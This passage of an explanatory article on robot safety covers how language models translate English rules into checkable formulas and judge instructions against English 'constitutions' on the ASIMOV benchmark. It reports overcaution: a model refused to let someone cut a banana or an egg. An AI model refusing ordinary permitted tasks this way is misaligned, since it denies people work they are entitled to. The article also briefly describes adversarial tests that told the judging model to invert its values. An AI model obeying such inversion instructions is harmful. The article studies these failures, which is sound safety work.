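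Agreement between repeated translations was weak evidence that they were correct. In tests on a logic with time limits, GPT-5.2 gave the same formula every time for some instructions, and 37.5 per cent of those formulas were wrong. Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone but still could not reliably separate correct formulas from wrong ones.

To decide which formulas to accept, the system uses n examples whose correct translations are known. It accepts as many formulas as it can while keeping:

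(number accepted but wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 600 examples and a limit of 10 per cent, the system may accept up to 59 wrong formulas. If new instructions resemble the examples, the expected rate of accepted errors also stays within 10 per cent.

This rate is a share of all instructions, including those the system declines. At the 10 per cent limit, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's translations, so up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding the limit. In tests on temporal logic without time limits, the system could meet the 10 per cent limit only by declining every instruction.

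GPT-5.2, working from twenty examples, initially got 48 per cent of the formulas wrong. A smaller model trained specifically for this benchmark was wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, so some of GPT-5.2's errors probably concern the benchmark's conventions more than the meaning of English. Wang and colleagues also found 114 instructions that the benchmark pairs with conflicting reference formulas. No translator could match all of those formulas, and a robot that receives such an instruction would do better to ask what the user means.

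### Rules that stay in English

A designer can avoid translation by leaving the rules in English and having a model judge each instruction against them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution. It quotes a remark roboticists made in 2009 about Asimov's laws, that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A model that takes in text and images can now apply English rules without anyone programming them.

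One of their examples is close to the kitchen rule. The model receives a picture of a kitchen and an instruction for a robot chef to leave it unattended with the stove on. It classifies the instruction as breaking a rule about addressing potential hazards, especially fire, and generates a suggestion to turn the stove off first. Nobody had to define "unattended" or write a rule specifically about stoves.

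The researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure how often such judgements agree with people's. They took photographs of ordinary homes and offices and used an image generator to add hazards, such as a small child next to the robot. They also used injury reports from American hospitals and dilemmas from science fiction. Language models wrote instructions for each situation, and people voted on whether each instruction in a sample was undesirable.

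Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions. Models derived the rules in many of them from the images, and repeatedly amended some to cover exceptions. In the adversarial tests, the researchers told the judging model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal tests | Adversarial tests | Average |
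|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The reported top score of 84.3 per cent is an average of the two kinds of test. In normal tests, the same constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points over having no rules. Even that comparison isn't exact, because the model without a constitution was given a different question. Choosing the best of 339 constitutions by their scores on the same benchmark probably also inflates the top score slightly.

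The constitution helps most when the model's own values are unreliable. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules rely less on the model's idea of goodness. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area requires no moral judgement. Gordon gives a similar reason for replacing the First Law with testable properties. But the best constitution is about as long as a short novel, so people would struggle to review it, and the researchers claim ease of review as one of the main advantages of rules in English.

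These models can also misapply a simple rule. In a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also refused to let someone cut an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues point out that people disagree about the egg, but the banana was plainly a mistake. They say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

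RoboGuard could make the same mistake if its translator classed a banana as fragile, but the mistake would appear as a formula that somebody could inspect and that the checker would apply consistently. When a model judges each instruction directly, no separate stage produces such a formula or applies it consistently. The benchmark scores combine errors in seeing the scene with errors in judging it, so they do not show which kind is more common.

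*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, reports that models perform differently on text than on images or video. It also finds that models do not reliably stay within the physical limits of a particular robot body, and that smaller or faster models are typically less accurate. Speed matters especially for robots, because a slow model may give its judgement after the robot has already moved.

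Google DeepMind, which developed the benchmark, does not rely on these judgements alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems handle hazards such as collisions. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, the Gemini Robotics 2 release of 30 July 2026 added another version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* argues that such a benchmark tests the model's behaviour but does not certify a complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

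### Whether designers still have to list everything

Ravichandran and colleagues needed only three rules to cover an office floor, a laboratory and an outdoor office park, with people and objects that changed from trial to trial. This is the strongest evidence that translation widens the domain. Nobody had to list the forbidden regions, because when a new person appeared on the map, the translator wrote the restriction that a designer would otherwise have had to anticipate. The same design could in principle protect files, with a directory listing as the map and functions such as "delete" and "archive" in place of driving.

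But the designer still has to list the robot's functions and describe their effects. A rule can protect only what the perception software is able to put on the map. The language model lists which things in the scene the rule covers, using what it learned in training about hammers, doorways and construction sites. It can include many cases that a designer would forget, but it may omit others, and the checker cannot detect the omission.

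The old methods also had an unverified step, since a person could write a formula that failed to express the rule, but that person usually had time to test it and show it to colleagues. RoboGuard produces new formulas while the robot works, and nobody reviews them before the robot acts on them. In the safety chip, expert review removed the violations caused by translation errors, but it was practical only because the rules were few and fixed in advance.

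Designers can choose how much of this review to keep. At a fixed site, a model could draft the formulas and an expert could correct them before the robot starts, which saves labour. Where conditions change from minute to minute, a person could review only the general rules and the translator's results on test scenes. RoboGuard's 2.3 and 5.2 per cent are results of this kind, and they apply to scenes and attacks like those in the tests.
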